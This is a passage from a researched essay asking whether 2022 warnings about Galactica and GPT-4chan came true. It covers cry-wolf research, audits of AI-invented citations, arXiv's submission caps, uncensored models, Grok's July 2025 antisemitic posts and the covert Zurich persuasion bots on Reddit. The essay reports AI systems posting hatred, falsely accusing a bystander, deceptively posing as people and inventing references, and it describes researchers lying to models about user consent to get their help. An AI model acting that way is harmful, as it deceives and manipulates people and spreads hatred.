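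If the harm had happened, it would have favored the second critic by 0.6 to 0.1, or 6 to 1. An observer would learn more about these two critics from the harm than from a quiet year.

The absence of reported harm is even weaker evidence if people might have missed the harm. Suppose they notice it only half the time. The first critic's 10% estimate then implies a 95% chance that nobody sees any harm (1 − 0.1 × 0.5), and the second critic's 60% estimate implies a 70% chance (1 − 0.6 × 0.5). The absence of reports then favors the first critic's estimate by only about 1.36 to 1.

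A long record is more informative. If the two critics made five forecasts with the same probabilities and none of the harms appeared, the odds would be 2.25⁵, or about 58 to 1, in favor of the first critic. Repeated failures should therefore count against someone who keeps giving high probabilities, and the crying-wolf charge is sensible to that extent. But the calculation assumes that the forecasts are independent. If all five rest on one mistaken belief about how readers react to false text, they amount to little more than a single forecast.

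The critic's confidence also matters. If one critic gave a 10% chance of harm, another gave 1%, and no harm followed, their forecasts would look about equally good, because they had given that outcome probabilities of 90% and 99%. Most of the 2022 critics gave no number, so their opponents can assume they were certain.

### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Many people assume that each false alarm about AI makes the next warning less effective, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Researchers have mostly studied this effect with weather, where warnings are frequent and there are good records of what happened. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote a book about it, *Cry Wolf* (1984), with a chapter on trying to restore credibility by explaining what caused a false alarm. Studies since then have had mixed results.

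In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States where larger and smaller shares of warnings were false alarms. Other things being equal, where that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher. They did not observe whether people had ignored the warnings.

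In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning in their area. Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or otherwise protected themselves, but they didn't seem to know that they had more false alarms. Almost 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of tornado warnings were false. People seem unlikely to lose trust over errors they haven't noticed, so some other difference between the counties may explain part of the result.

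Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no such effect in a larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether that person had acted on a warning, and people who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. About 58% said that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time, though 44% said it would make them more critical. The surveys relied on people's own accounts of their behavior. They could also easily have missed a modest effect, because false alarm rates were similar across counties, averaging close to 90% of warnings.

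Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher controls the false alarms. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, had students play the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 of play money, and failing to salt before a frost cost $5,000. By the decision rule above, with r = 1, a manager should salt whenever the chance of frost is at least 1,000/5,000, or 20%. A computer gave advice, but different groups got advice based on different thresholds. This is how each threshold worked out for a manager who always followed it, along with the average trust of the students who received the advice:

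| Advises salt when chance of frost is at least | Warnings | False alarms | Missed frosts | Total cost | Trust (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 | 2.76 |

The cheapest policy gave a false alarm almost two thirds of the time. The policy with the fewest false alarms was the most expensive because it missed 11 of the 18 frosts. Students trusted it at least as much as the other policies, but their decisions matched its advice no more often than those of students who had received no advice. The published version, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), concluded that very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, while a slight reduction made no significant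 difference.

Telling students the probability of frost did help. With this information, students with the 20% threshold made better decisions and followed the advice more often, even though the advice was wrong just as often as before. The 354 students in the analysis were playing for a few dollars, so the exact sizes of these effects may not carry over to real dangers.

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports a larger online experiment with 2,000 people in Britain. In each of ten rounds, participants had 500 points, saw a forecast of extreme weather, and said how much they would pay for protection. One group had false alarms in 48% of the first nine rounds, against 13% for a group with accurate forecasts. When a warning came in the tenth round, the group with many false alarms offered 305 points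 on average and the group with accurate forecasts offered 330, which is a small cry-wolf effect. A third group, whose forecasts had often missed extreme weather, offered 349 points.

People may also tire of warnings for reasons other than false alarms. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) studied more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. A working paper from the same project, *Civil response to government alerts declines during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, used location data from 17 million mobile devices and found that people hurried to shelter at first but responded less strongly over time. The Russian attacks were real, so the decline can't simply be a judgment that the alerts were wrong.

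Warnings about AI differ from all of these because they are much rarer, come from many people who disagree with one another, and seldom tell the audience what to do. A reader who sees Marcus proved wrong might trust him less, or trust every critic of AI less, and tornado surveys can't show which. But the weather research gives little reason to think that one or two false alarms make an audience stop listening.

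People also seem to care about why an alarm was false. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, many respondents volunteered an opinion on whether the warning had been justified. Some described an honest mistake about an uncertain threat, while others complained that "they lied to us". The US National Weather Service makes the same distinction between its forecasters and the boy who cried wolf, who was trying to trick people. Forecasters can make an honest mistake easier to recognize by stating their uncertainty in advance, as the computer did for some of LeClerc's students. Readers of the 2022 warnings usually couldn't tell whether the critic thought the risk of harm was 10% or 60%.

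## Whether a flood of false science followed

Nobody appears to have publicly traced a false paper, a fraud or an injury to Galactica since its weights became public. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, monitors AI incidents. Its entry on Galactica, *Meta's Galactica AI Pulled After Spreading Misinformation and Harmful Content* (2022), attributes harm directly to the model's outputs, but the entry dates from a week after the launch, has an AI-generated summary, and concerns text the demo generated for visitors.

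This lack of cases is weak evidence that there were none. Catalogs of AI incidents depend heavily on news stories, and journalists had little reason to follow Galactica after the demo closed. Fraudsters have no reason to name the model they used, and an editor who finds a fake reference usually can't tell which model generated it.

The timing and scale of later events are better evidence. ChatGPT soon had a far larger audience than Galactica, whose largest version was getting only hundreds of downloads a month in 2026. There is no sign that anyone built a popular tool from one of those downloads. The audits below show that invented references in scientific papers increased fastest from the middle of 2024, when much better models than Galactica were free to use in a browser. Galactica's share of the problem is therefore probably tiny.

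### How many papers people write with AI

The forecast about language models in general is much easier to test, because researchers have now examined millions of papers. Among other things, they have measured how many authors use AI to write at all.

Chatbots overuse certain words, such as "delves". A sudden rise in such words across thousands of papers shows roughly how many authors had help, though it can't prove that any particular author did. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), by Dmitry Kobak and others, applied this method to abstracts in PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and estimated that language models had processed at least 10% of those from 2024. The true figure was probably much higher, because the method missed AI-edited abstracts that contained none of the telltale words.

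Other researchers, including Weixin Liang, asked language models to write sample texts and compared their vocabulary with that of real papers. The weakness of this approach is that its estimates depend on which model researchers use and how they prompt it. Two teams that applied it to the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 arrived at 18% and 35%.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, found a way to get closer to the true figure without sample texts. Suppose that a share β of papers had help from AI. Let p₀ be the chance that a paper written without AI contains a certain word, and p₁ the chance that an AI-assisted paper does. The share of all papers that contain the word is then

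q = (1 − β) × p₀ + β × p₁,

which gives

β = (q − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀).

Nobody can observe p₁ directly, but it can't be more than 1, so β is at least (q − p₀) / (1 − p₀). For example, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, while the trend from before ChatGPT would have put it at 33%, so at least 0.17 / 0.67 of the abstracts, or 25%, must have had help from AI.

One word gives a low minimum, because many AI-assisted abstracts don't contain it. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted papers that contained any of a large group of telltale words. Nearly every AI-assisted paper contains at least one of them, so p₁ is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true share. In simulations, the method came within 2 percentage points of the right answer. These are their estimates for about 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025:

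| Text examined | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Main sections of the paper | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The estimates assume that people's own vocabulary kept following its earlier trend. Scientists who read a lot of AI text may start to write like it, which would make the estimates too high, while others now avoid words like "delves", which would make them too low. Surveys offer some support for the estimates. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, more than 70% of respondents said they used language models for help with writing.

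A paper can be sound even if AI helped with its wording. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 37% of 2025 papers from countries where most people speak English natively had such help, compared with 72% elsewhere. The figure was 28% for Britain and 85% for South Korea. A Korean biologist who once struggled to describe a good experiment in English can now do it easily, which helps readers. Authors also used AI about twice as often in discussion sections as in methods sections, for passages of equal length. The 89% is therefore the share of papers in which AI could have introduced an error, whether or not it did.

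### Invented references

References are the easiest place to look for such errors, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in two large databases of scholarly work, used a language model to remove references to sources such as news articles, and looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar. Some real references fail such a search because they are oddly formatted or the work is obscure. The researchers therefore measured how many failed before people used language models, and counted only the increase since then as invented.

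The failure rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and then began to rise. By August 2025 it had reached these levels above the old rate:

| Collection | Contents | Invented references, as a share of all references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
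| SSRN | Preprints in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Journal articles in biomedicine | 0.27% | 8,140 |

A preprint is a paper posted online, usually before other scientists review it. Zhao and colleagues extended the trend to the end of the year and estimated that these four collections would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025. The data end in August, so the estimate is less precise than it looks.

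A second audit used a stricter method and found far fewer fabricated references. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, led the audit, which covered about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central and appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), Topaz's team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026.

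Both audits found that invented references increased, but their estimates are far apart. The PubMed Central papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means about 14 invented references per hundred papers. Topaz's team found 0.57 per hundred papers, even several months later. Part of the gap comes from what they counted. Topaz's team looked for individual references that it could identify as fabricated, and had people check the results. Zhao and colleagues didn't have to decide whether any particular reference was fake, so their method catches more, but anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate their estimate. They also found more unmatched references in papers with stronger signs of AI writing, so AI probably explains much of the rise. The true number is probably between the two estimates.

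Computer science conferences have the same problem, even those whose authors study language models. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked all the papers from 2024 and 2025 at three leading conferences on language processing. Nearly 300 contained an invented reference, and half of those were from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. GPTZero, which makes software to detect AI writing, reported 100 invented references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the biggest AI conferences.

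*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers the literature on teaching computer science, where the numbers are smaller. The SIGCSE Technical Symposium, a conference on that subject, had 3 confirmed cases in its 2025 proceedings and 17 in 2026, spread over seven publications. Of 464 suspicious references across the field, the researchers confirmed only 30, so anyone who relies on an automatic detector alone could accuse many innocent people.

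These audits end by early 2026, and models have improved since then. In late November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), a weekly list of articles about scientific publishing, had the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". That may prove right, but invented references already published will remain in the literature unless somebody corrects them. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, 林's (2026) interview for Chinese readers, Topaz said that journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers his team found.

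### Who makes these mistakes

Simon Greenhill had expected paper mills and cheats to benefit most from Galactica. If mills were behind most invented references, a small number of papers should be full of them. Zhao and colleagues instead found many papers with a few invented references among mostly real ones. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with up to 10% unmatched references rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.018 points.

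People who posted papers with invented references on arXiv had 62% fewer earlier publications than comparable authors, and about a third had none. Invented references were rarer in papers by large teams, perhaps because more people had a chance to notice them. Experienced researchers can miss them too. Topaz became interested in the subject after using a chatbot to polish a commentary. He knew about hallucination and checked every reference, but a journal editor still found one that the chatbot had made up.

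This doesn't rule out a boom in paper mills. A competent mill could copy its references from real papers and invent only the data, and an audit of titles wouldn't catch it. Zhao and colleagues point out that real references that don't support the author's claim are probably more common than invented ones and much harder to detect. Nobody has a good count of such references, or of false findings that AI produced.

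An invented reference shows that the author cited something without reading it. That is a reason to distrust the paper, though its main result may still be correct.

### Michael Black's prediction, step by step

Black had expected more than stray errors. He thought fakes would enter journals, earn real researchers undeserved credit and build up a citation record. The audits provide evidence about each step.

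False text did get into journals. Zhao and colleagues looked at 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and later appeared in a journal. They estimate that 85.3% of the invented references survived editing and peer review. arXiv's moderators, who screen papers briefly and don't aim to check references, let through an estimated 78.8% of invented references. In November 2022, The Conversation had worried that reviewers were already short of time and that fake science might become "harder than ever to weed out", which was a good guess, at least for references.

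Real scientists were credited with work that didn't exist. When a name on an invented paper matched a real person, that person had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than people credited on comparable real references. Famous names appear more often in training data, so language models tend to produce them. Other credited authors are invented. *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) describes such researchers in the scholarly record, with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen.

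Some evidence also supports the last step. Google Scholar lists a growing number of works that other papers cite but that don't seem to exist. Authors may have copied these references from one another, as Black expected, although people who ask similar models similar questions could also get the same fake title independently. The audit could have missed the most cited fakes, because Zhao and colleagues counted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title.

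The warnings came true to a limited extent. Even by the higher of the two estimates, fewer than 1% of references in three of the four collections are invented in this way, and no one has shown that fake papers have changed what scientists in any field believe. Many fakes have appeared so far, but they are shallow rather than the "deep scientific fakes" that Black predicted, and a reader can expose them by searching for the title.

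### New rules and what they cost honest authors

arXiv shows the strain best, because it publishes its numbers and relies on volunteer moderators. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced on the site's behalf that it had received 40,363 submissions in September 2026. In September 2024 it had received 20,569, and in September 2016 only 9,869. The number had therefore doubled in eight years and then doubled again in two. The September submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

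arXiv had already tightened its rules a year earlier. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that arXiv's computer science section would accept review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Review articles summarize other people's research, so a chatbot can write one without new experiments.

*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) tested the reasoning behind arXiv's rule, for which arXiv had published no numbers. Language models had written a larger share of reviews than of other papers, but because other papers are much more common, almost six times as many of them were written by AI. The rule therefore misses most AI-generated papers. It also affects some subjects far more than others, and the Computers and Society category could lose half its papers. People who study technology's effects on society write many reviews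 and position papers, and under the rule they may have to wait months for a journal before sharing this work on arXiv.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv went further and limited how many papers a person can submit, whatever the subject. Avasthi (2026), a scientist who opposes the cap, says it allows two submissions a calendar month and three active ones at a time, with rejected papers counting toward the total. Avasthi acknowledges the pressure on the moderators but objects that volunteers' free time now determines how much science people can share. Someone with automated equipment and AI tools might honestly produce new results days apart. Avasthi's post is an example of honest AI-assisted writing. It opens by disclosing that Claude organized it from Avasthi's grievances and that Avasthi then argued with Claude and revised the draft.

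The cap restricts a productive honest scientist as much as somebody who posts rubbish. Large groups can get around it, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) noticed, because it applies only to the person who submits the paper and not to all of its authors. It may therefore restrict a lone researcher more than a paper mill with plenty of people to submit its papers.

The first month's figures don't show much effect from the cap. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) put October's total at 42,000, or about 1,355 papers a day, compared with 1,345 in September. One month is too little to judge the cap by. Boboris called it a stopgap while arXiv works out better practices and improves its moderation tools.

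By mid-October, computer science conferences were imposing caps too, according to the headline of another edition of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026). Journals have mostly tried to regulate how authors use AI, but Holzwarth and colleagues note that many authors ignore the guidelines or don't disclose their use. A March 2026 article in the journal *PNAS* concluded that the policies had failed to curb the surge in AI-assisted writing.

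Topaz would rather have journals check references automatically before they send a paper to reviewers. This seems better than a cap because it targets the actual error and takes an honest author a few minutes at most, provided that a person looks at whatever the software flags. It would not catch invented data.

### What scientists gained

Scientists use language models heavily because they find them useful. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. They put most of that time into more research. Nearly half used AI every day.

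Several of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI. The savings are the scientists' own estimates, and people can misjudge how long a task would have taken without help. But even if the true figure were half as large, it would be a big gain for people whose time is expensive and scarce.

The same scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of time spent checking what AI had produced. AI can suggest experiments much faster than people can carry them out in the lab.

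OpenAI's own study, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), covers more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of their scientific requests. After about a third of requests, they asked the model to clarify, check or revise its answer, and they did this more often when the task needed more expertise. In the other two thirds, they may still have checked the answer outside ChatGPT, for example by opening the cited paper or rerunning the calculation, which ChatGPT's records don't show.

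Tools for finding literature have also improved since Galactica, which cited from memory. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced 274,000 references without looking anything up. Only 40–50% of them existed, and about nine in ten of the real ones were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field. Models invent fewer references when they search the web first, but still invent some. They also sometimes give web addresses for pages that never existed. The researchers distinguished these from dead links by checking whether a web archive had ever saved the page.

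Better tools can still lead to more errors overall. If a tool makes half as many mistakes per reference but people use it for four times as many references, the number of mistakes doubles. Zhao and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in 2024, when chatbots began to search the web and assemble whole reference lists.

### How checking changes what fluent output is worth

A fluent answer that is often wrong can be useful or worse than useless, depending on how easily someone can check it. Suppose an answer is right with probability p and saves V minutes when it is. Acting on a wrong one costs L minutes, and a check that catches every error takes c minutes. On average, an unchecked answer is worth

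p × V − (1 − p) × L,

and a checked one is worth

p × V − c.

A hypothetical tool suggests the right reference 37% of the time, about Galactica's rate on real passages, and every other suggestion is harmful. If a right suggestion saves 10 minutes and a wrong one in a published paper causes two hours of trouble, the author loses about 72 minutes on average by using a suggestion unchecked. With a two-minute check, the author gains a little under 2 minutes per suggestion. If the check takes five minutes, the author is better off without the tool.

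When a computer can check answers with very little computation, even a low success rate can be enough. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of solving it at least once in 500 independent attempts, and the checker can identify a correct answer. Galactica produced a right answer within 100 attempts for 98% of the school mathematics problems it was given, but visitors to the demo had no such checker and saw one attempt at a time.

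Mathematics suits this approach especially well because people and language models can write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Readers don't need to trust a proof's author, but they do need to be sure that the statement being proved is the theorem in question and that the checking program is sound.

Most of science has nothing like Lean. A computer can confirm in seconds that a cited paper exists, but it takes an informed reader to judge whether the paper supports the claim, and a trial to find out whether a drug works. In those fields, AI has made it easier to write up a result without making it equally easy to find out whether the result is true, which is close to what critics feared in 2022.

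### The verdict on the forecasts

The forecasts specific to Galactica failed, as far as anyone can tell. It was not the tipping point Gary Marcus had feared, and there is no sign that it became a favorite of paper mills. Meta's decision to close the demo can't explain much of this, since the weights stayed public. ChatGPT gives some idea of what would have happened if Meta had left the demo up. It too was free, ran in a browser and invented references, and it reached far more people than Galactica probably would have. Yet the fastest rise in invented references began only about eighteen months after its release. Another few weeks of the Galactica demo would probably have made no measurable difference to the scientific literature.

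The forecast about language models as a class did much better. Black was right that false text would get into journals and reference lists and that busy reviewers would miss most of it, and he said so when there were almost no examples. Yann LeCun's reply that such misuse largely hadn't happened was reasonable in November 2022 but a poor guide to the next three years. There isn't evidence for a stronger reading of Black's forecast, in which fakes mislead whole fields of science. Researchers have counted false references because they are easy to count, but nobody has found a way to count false results, so that part of the argument remains unsettled.

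## Whether automated hate speech and hidden bots followed

GPT-4chan's critics feared that people would download the model and use it to automate harassment. Nobody appears to have documented a case of this. In 2025, the chatbot Grok posted praise of Hitler, and University of Zurich researchers secretly tested AI comments on Reddit's r/changemyview forum, but neither incident depended on GPT-4chan.

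### What became of GPT-4chan

The AI Incident Database's entry on GPT-4chan, *Incident 259*, cites two news articles from 2022, both about Kilcher's own bots, and lists nothing later. It describes the allegedly harmed party as "internet social platform users", which could be almost anyone. The OECD's *AI Bot Trained on 4chan Floods Forum with Hate Speech* (2022) contains a stronger claim, that the bots "caused significant harm to online communities". But that sentence is labelled as AI-generated, and the entry gives no example of anyone who was harmed.

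An entry of this kind shows only that somebody published an allegation. The AI Incident Database's guide for editors, quoted in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving AI, so editors can add one without confirming that anyone was harmed. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about the cause and extent of harm is unavoidable. The lack of an entry proves even less, because much of the harm from AI goes unreported.

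Later references to the model can also make one event look like several. *The Age of Synthetic Realities* (2023), a survey of AI-generated media, uses GPT-4chan as its example of spam and harassment by language models, but it describes Kilcher's original posts, not a new attack.

Kilcher's records of the bots' conversations would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have published a study of them. So the objection that the bots made /pol/ worse has about as much support as it did in 2022. The bots probably did a little harm, and there is no evidence that they radicalized anyone. Kilcher doesn't deserve much credit if the harm was small. Kurenkov reported in The Gradient that the project's written messages on Discord contained no discussion of possible harm.

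GPT-4chan doesn't seem to have done much for research either. Boing Boing (2022) quoted the model card's claim of "promising" early results in detecting toxic text, but researchers in that field have managed with general models. Microsoft's *(De)ToxiGen*, already public in June 2022, collected examples of veiled hatred and neutral remarks about 13 minority groups and had a language model write more. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024), which built a set of tests for hate-speech detectors, got "very toxic comments" out of GPT-3.5 with careful prompting, even though OpenAI had tried to train the model not to write them.

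More machine-written hateful text may not help these detectors anyway. *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets* reports that, in experiments with six collections of toxic posts, adding such text to a detector's training data improved its detection of condescending language but not of hate speech.

Scholars of internet regulation have drawn on the scandal more than on the model itself. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) opens with the scandal and points out that Hugging Face had no content policy at the time that covered such a case.

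### The supply of uncensored models

People had downloaded GPT-4chan about 1,400 times when Hugging Face blocked it, a small number by later standards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, found 11,598 "uncensored" models, which lack the usual training to decline harmful requests, among more than 700,000 models on Hugging Face. The number of new uncensored models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025, and the average one had 15,461 downloads.

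That average is misleading because a few models account for many of the downloads. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had 20 million, about 11% of the total. It is an ordinary base model that many people use for ordinary purposes.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted files differently and found 12,360 pages on Hugging Face connected with removing safeguards. Only 3,471 held original models. Compressed copies, which run on cheaper computers, made up 8,164, and the rest were mixtures of models or harmful training data. The researchers also found 1,643 software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that used or recommended an uncensored model.

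Both studies measured the supply of uncensored models, but neither shows how many of the people who downloaded them were extremists, or how many hateful posts those people made. An uncensored model will write racist abuse on request, but it will also write a violent scene for a novelist or help a security researcher whose requests other models refuse.

Critics in 2022 thought a lack of tools was holding hateful people back. *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’*, a forum post about the affair, doubted this at the time and expressed surprise that nobody had deployed a model trained on 4chan sooner. It also said the world was very close to a point where an anonymous post was as likely to come from a bot as from a person, but no reliable count exists to test that. The surprise was still a useful clue, because the archive and the base model had both been free for some time. Nobody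 seemed to want the result badly enough to make it, and people who enjoy posting hatred can do it themselves for free.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

The most famous case of a chatbot posting hatred came from a large company, Elon Musk's xAI, which also owns X, formerly Twitter. Users can tag its chatbot, Grok, in a conversation on X, and it replies in public.

Musk announced on 4 July 2025 that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that the company updated Grok's instructions that weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, an account named Cindy Steinberg called children who had died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok's replies linked Jewish surnames to anti-white activism and added "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. When a user asked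 which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler, and another reply recommended camps. Grok also called itself "MechaHitler".

Grok accused at least one bystander. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes a reply in which Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot and accused her of celebrating the children's deaths. NPR found what seemed to be the same video on TikTok from as early as 2021, four years before the flood, and the account Grok tagged appeared to be unrelated to her.

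xAI deleted posts, froze the account that Tuesday and restored it on Saturday with an apology. In the statement, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes, xAI blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model". According to Dataconomy, the faulty instructions included "tell it like it is" and "reflect the tone and context of the post". A bot that follows the second of these under an extremist's post will write like an extremist.

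Musk gave two other explanations. On 9 July he said Grok had been too eager to please its users. On 12 July, the day of the apology, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through Grok's instructions, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted by Maginative). This conflicts with xAI's claim that the model was not at fault, though both can be partly right. Instructions only bring out what a model has already learned to write, and xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X.

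Jeremy Blackburn, a computer scientist who helped compile the /pol/ archive that Kilcher used, told Czopek that all models are "'aligned' to some set of ideals or preferences". xAI called the episode isolated, according to The Decoder. But in May 2025, Grok's replies to questions about baseball and taxes had already brought up "white genocide", and other replies had cast doubt on how many Jews the Nazis murdered.

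Nobody outside xAI knows how many such posts there were. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.1 million posts from conversations with Grok between March and early October 2025. The researchers' software flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic and classed none as a threat or an attack on a group's identity.

That second result is hard to believe for a period that includes 8 July. The researchers could not collect posts that X had already deleted, so they call their figure a lower bound, and they deliberately sampled less in July. The software also seems to have reacted mostly to swearing, so it would probably miss a sly remark about somebody's surname. One flagged reply was a translation of condolences for flood victims in Nepal, which a user had requested in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curse words. The 0.09% is decent evidence that Grok seldom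 swears, but weak evidence about how often it is antisemitic.

Migliarini and colleagues also found that Grok's posts got 37.5% fewer replies and 8.3% fewer likes than people's posts in the same conversation. A chatbot's post may therefore have less influence than a person's, although an outburst from a company's official account gets more attention than one from an anonymous bot on /pol/ would.

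### Whether anyone needed a model like GPT-4chan

Kilcher had asked his critics for a harm that people couldn't cause with other free tools. The later cases mostly support him, because general models produced similar text without any training on a hateful forum:

| Case | Where the text came from | Special training on hateful posts? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay, 2016 | A general chatbot on Twitter | No |
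| Kilcher's bots, 2022 | GPT-J, fine-tuned on /pol/ | Yes |
| *GPT-HateCheck*, 2024 | GPT-3.5 with careful prompts | No |
| Grok, July 2025 | A general chatbot with new instructions | No, though its training text included posts from X |

Automated hate speech is older than good language models. Within hours of its release, the chatbot Tay was posting that the Holocaust was "made up", according to The Intercept (2025).

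AI did spread hatred in public, as forecast, but as far as anyone can tell, GPT-4chan was not the tool for it that people had predicted. In June 2022 GPT-4chan was more convenient for a troll than GPT-J. Within about a year, though, people were uploading uncensored versions of better models, and GPT-4chan's only remaining advantage was that it sounded more like 4chan.

The critics of 2022 worried mainly about anonymous trolls with a copy of the weights, but the trouble with Grok arose on a model that xAI ran itself, after the company changed its behavior for everyone with a few lines of instructions. That control also let xAI stop the trouble within a day, which nobody could have done with a thousand copies of GPT-4chan.

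### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In 2025, hidden bots also appeared on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran the bots to find out whether AI could change people's minds. Members of the forum award a "delta" to comments they find persuasive. The forum had 3.8 million members, as Ho (2025) reported in The Washington Post, and its rules banned AI-generated comments.

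The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and used dozens of accounts, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. Particle News gives the totals as 1,783 comments, more than 20,000 upvotes and 137 deltas, or about one delta for every 13 comments. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers read each comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful, but they apparently didn't consider it harmful to pose as a rape victim.

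They also had AI guess members' age, race, gender, politics and location and tailor replies to match. iAfrica reports that they told the models that the members had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", which was false. They probably included this claim because the models might otherwise have declined to help.

In a draft of their results, the researchers wrote that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as people's, judging by deltas, and that no member had ever said they suspected AI was involved. A delta is a rough measure, because it doesn't show whether anyone still held the new opinion a week later. On /pol/, by contrast, users soon noticed Kilcher's bots, which posted about ten times a minute. The Zurich accounts together posted about 15 times a day. Polite bots that post slowly are much harder to notice, and r/changemyview's members were there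 to be persuaded.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment afterwards. The moderators told the members in late April 2025, complained to the university and asked it to block publication. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes their main complaint, that the researchers had been "actively manipulating members of the subreddit rather than simply observing data". The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum to test how persuasive its models were, without experimenting on anyone there. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

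The university at first defended the project, saying that the study gave important insights, that risks such as trauma were minimal, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. But it gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands", as 404 Media reported, and the researchers then decided not to publish. They apologized and said they had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

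### What an ethics board would approve

Lauren Oakden-Rayner had said that Kilcher's experiment would never pass an ethics board. The Zurich study looks like a counterexample, because a university ethics committee reviewed it and let it go ahead.

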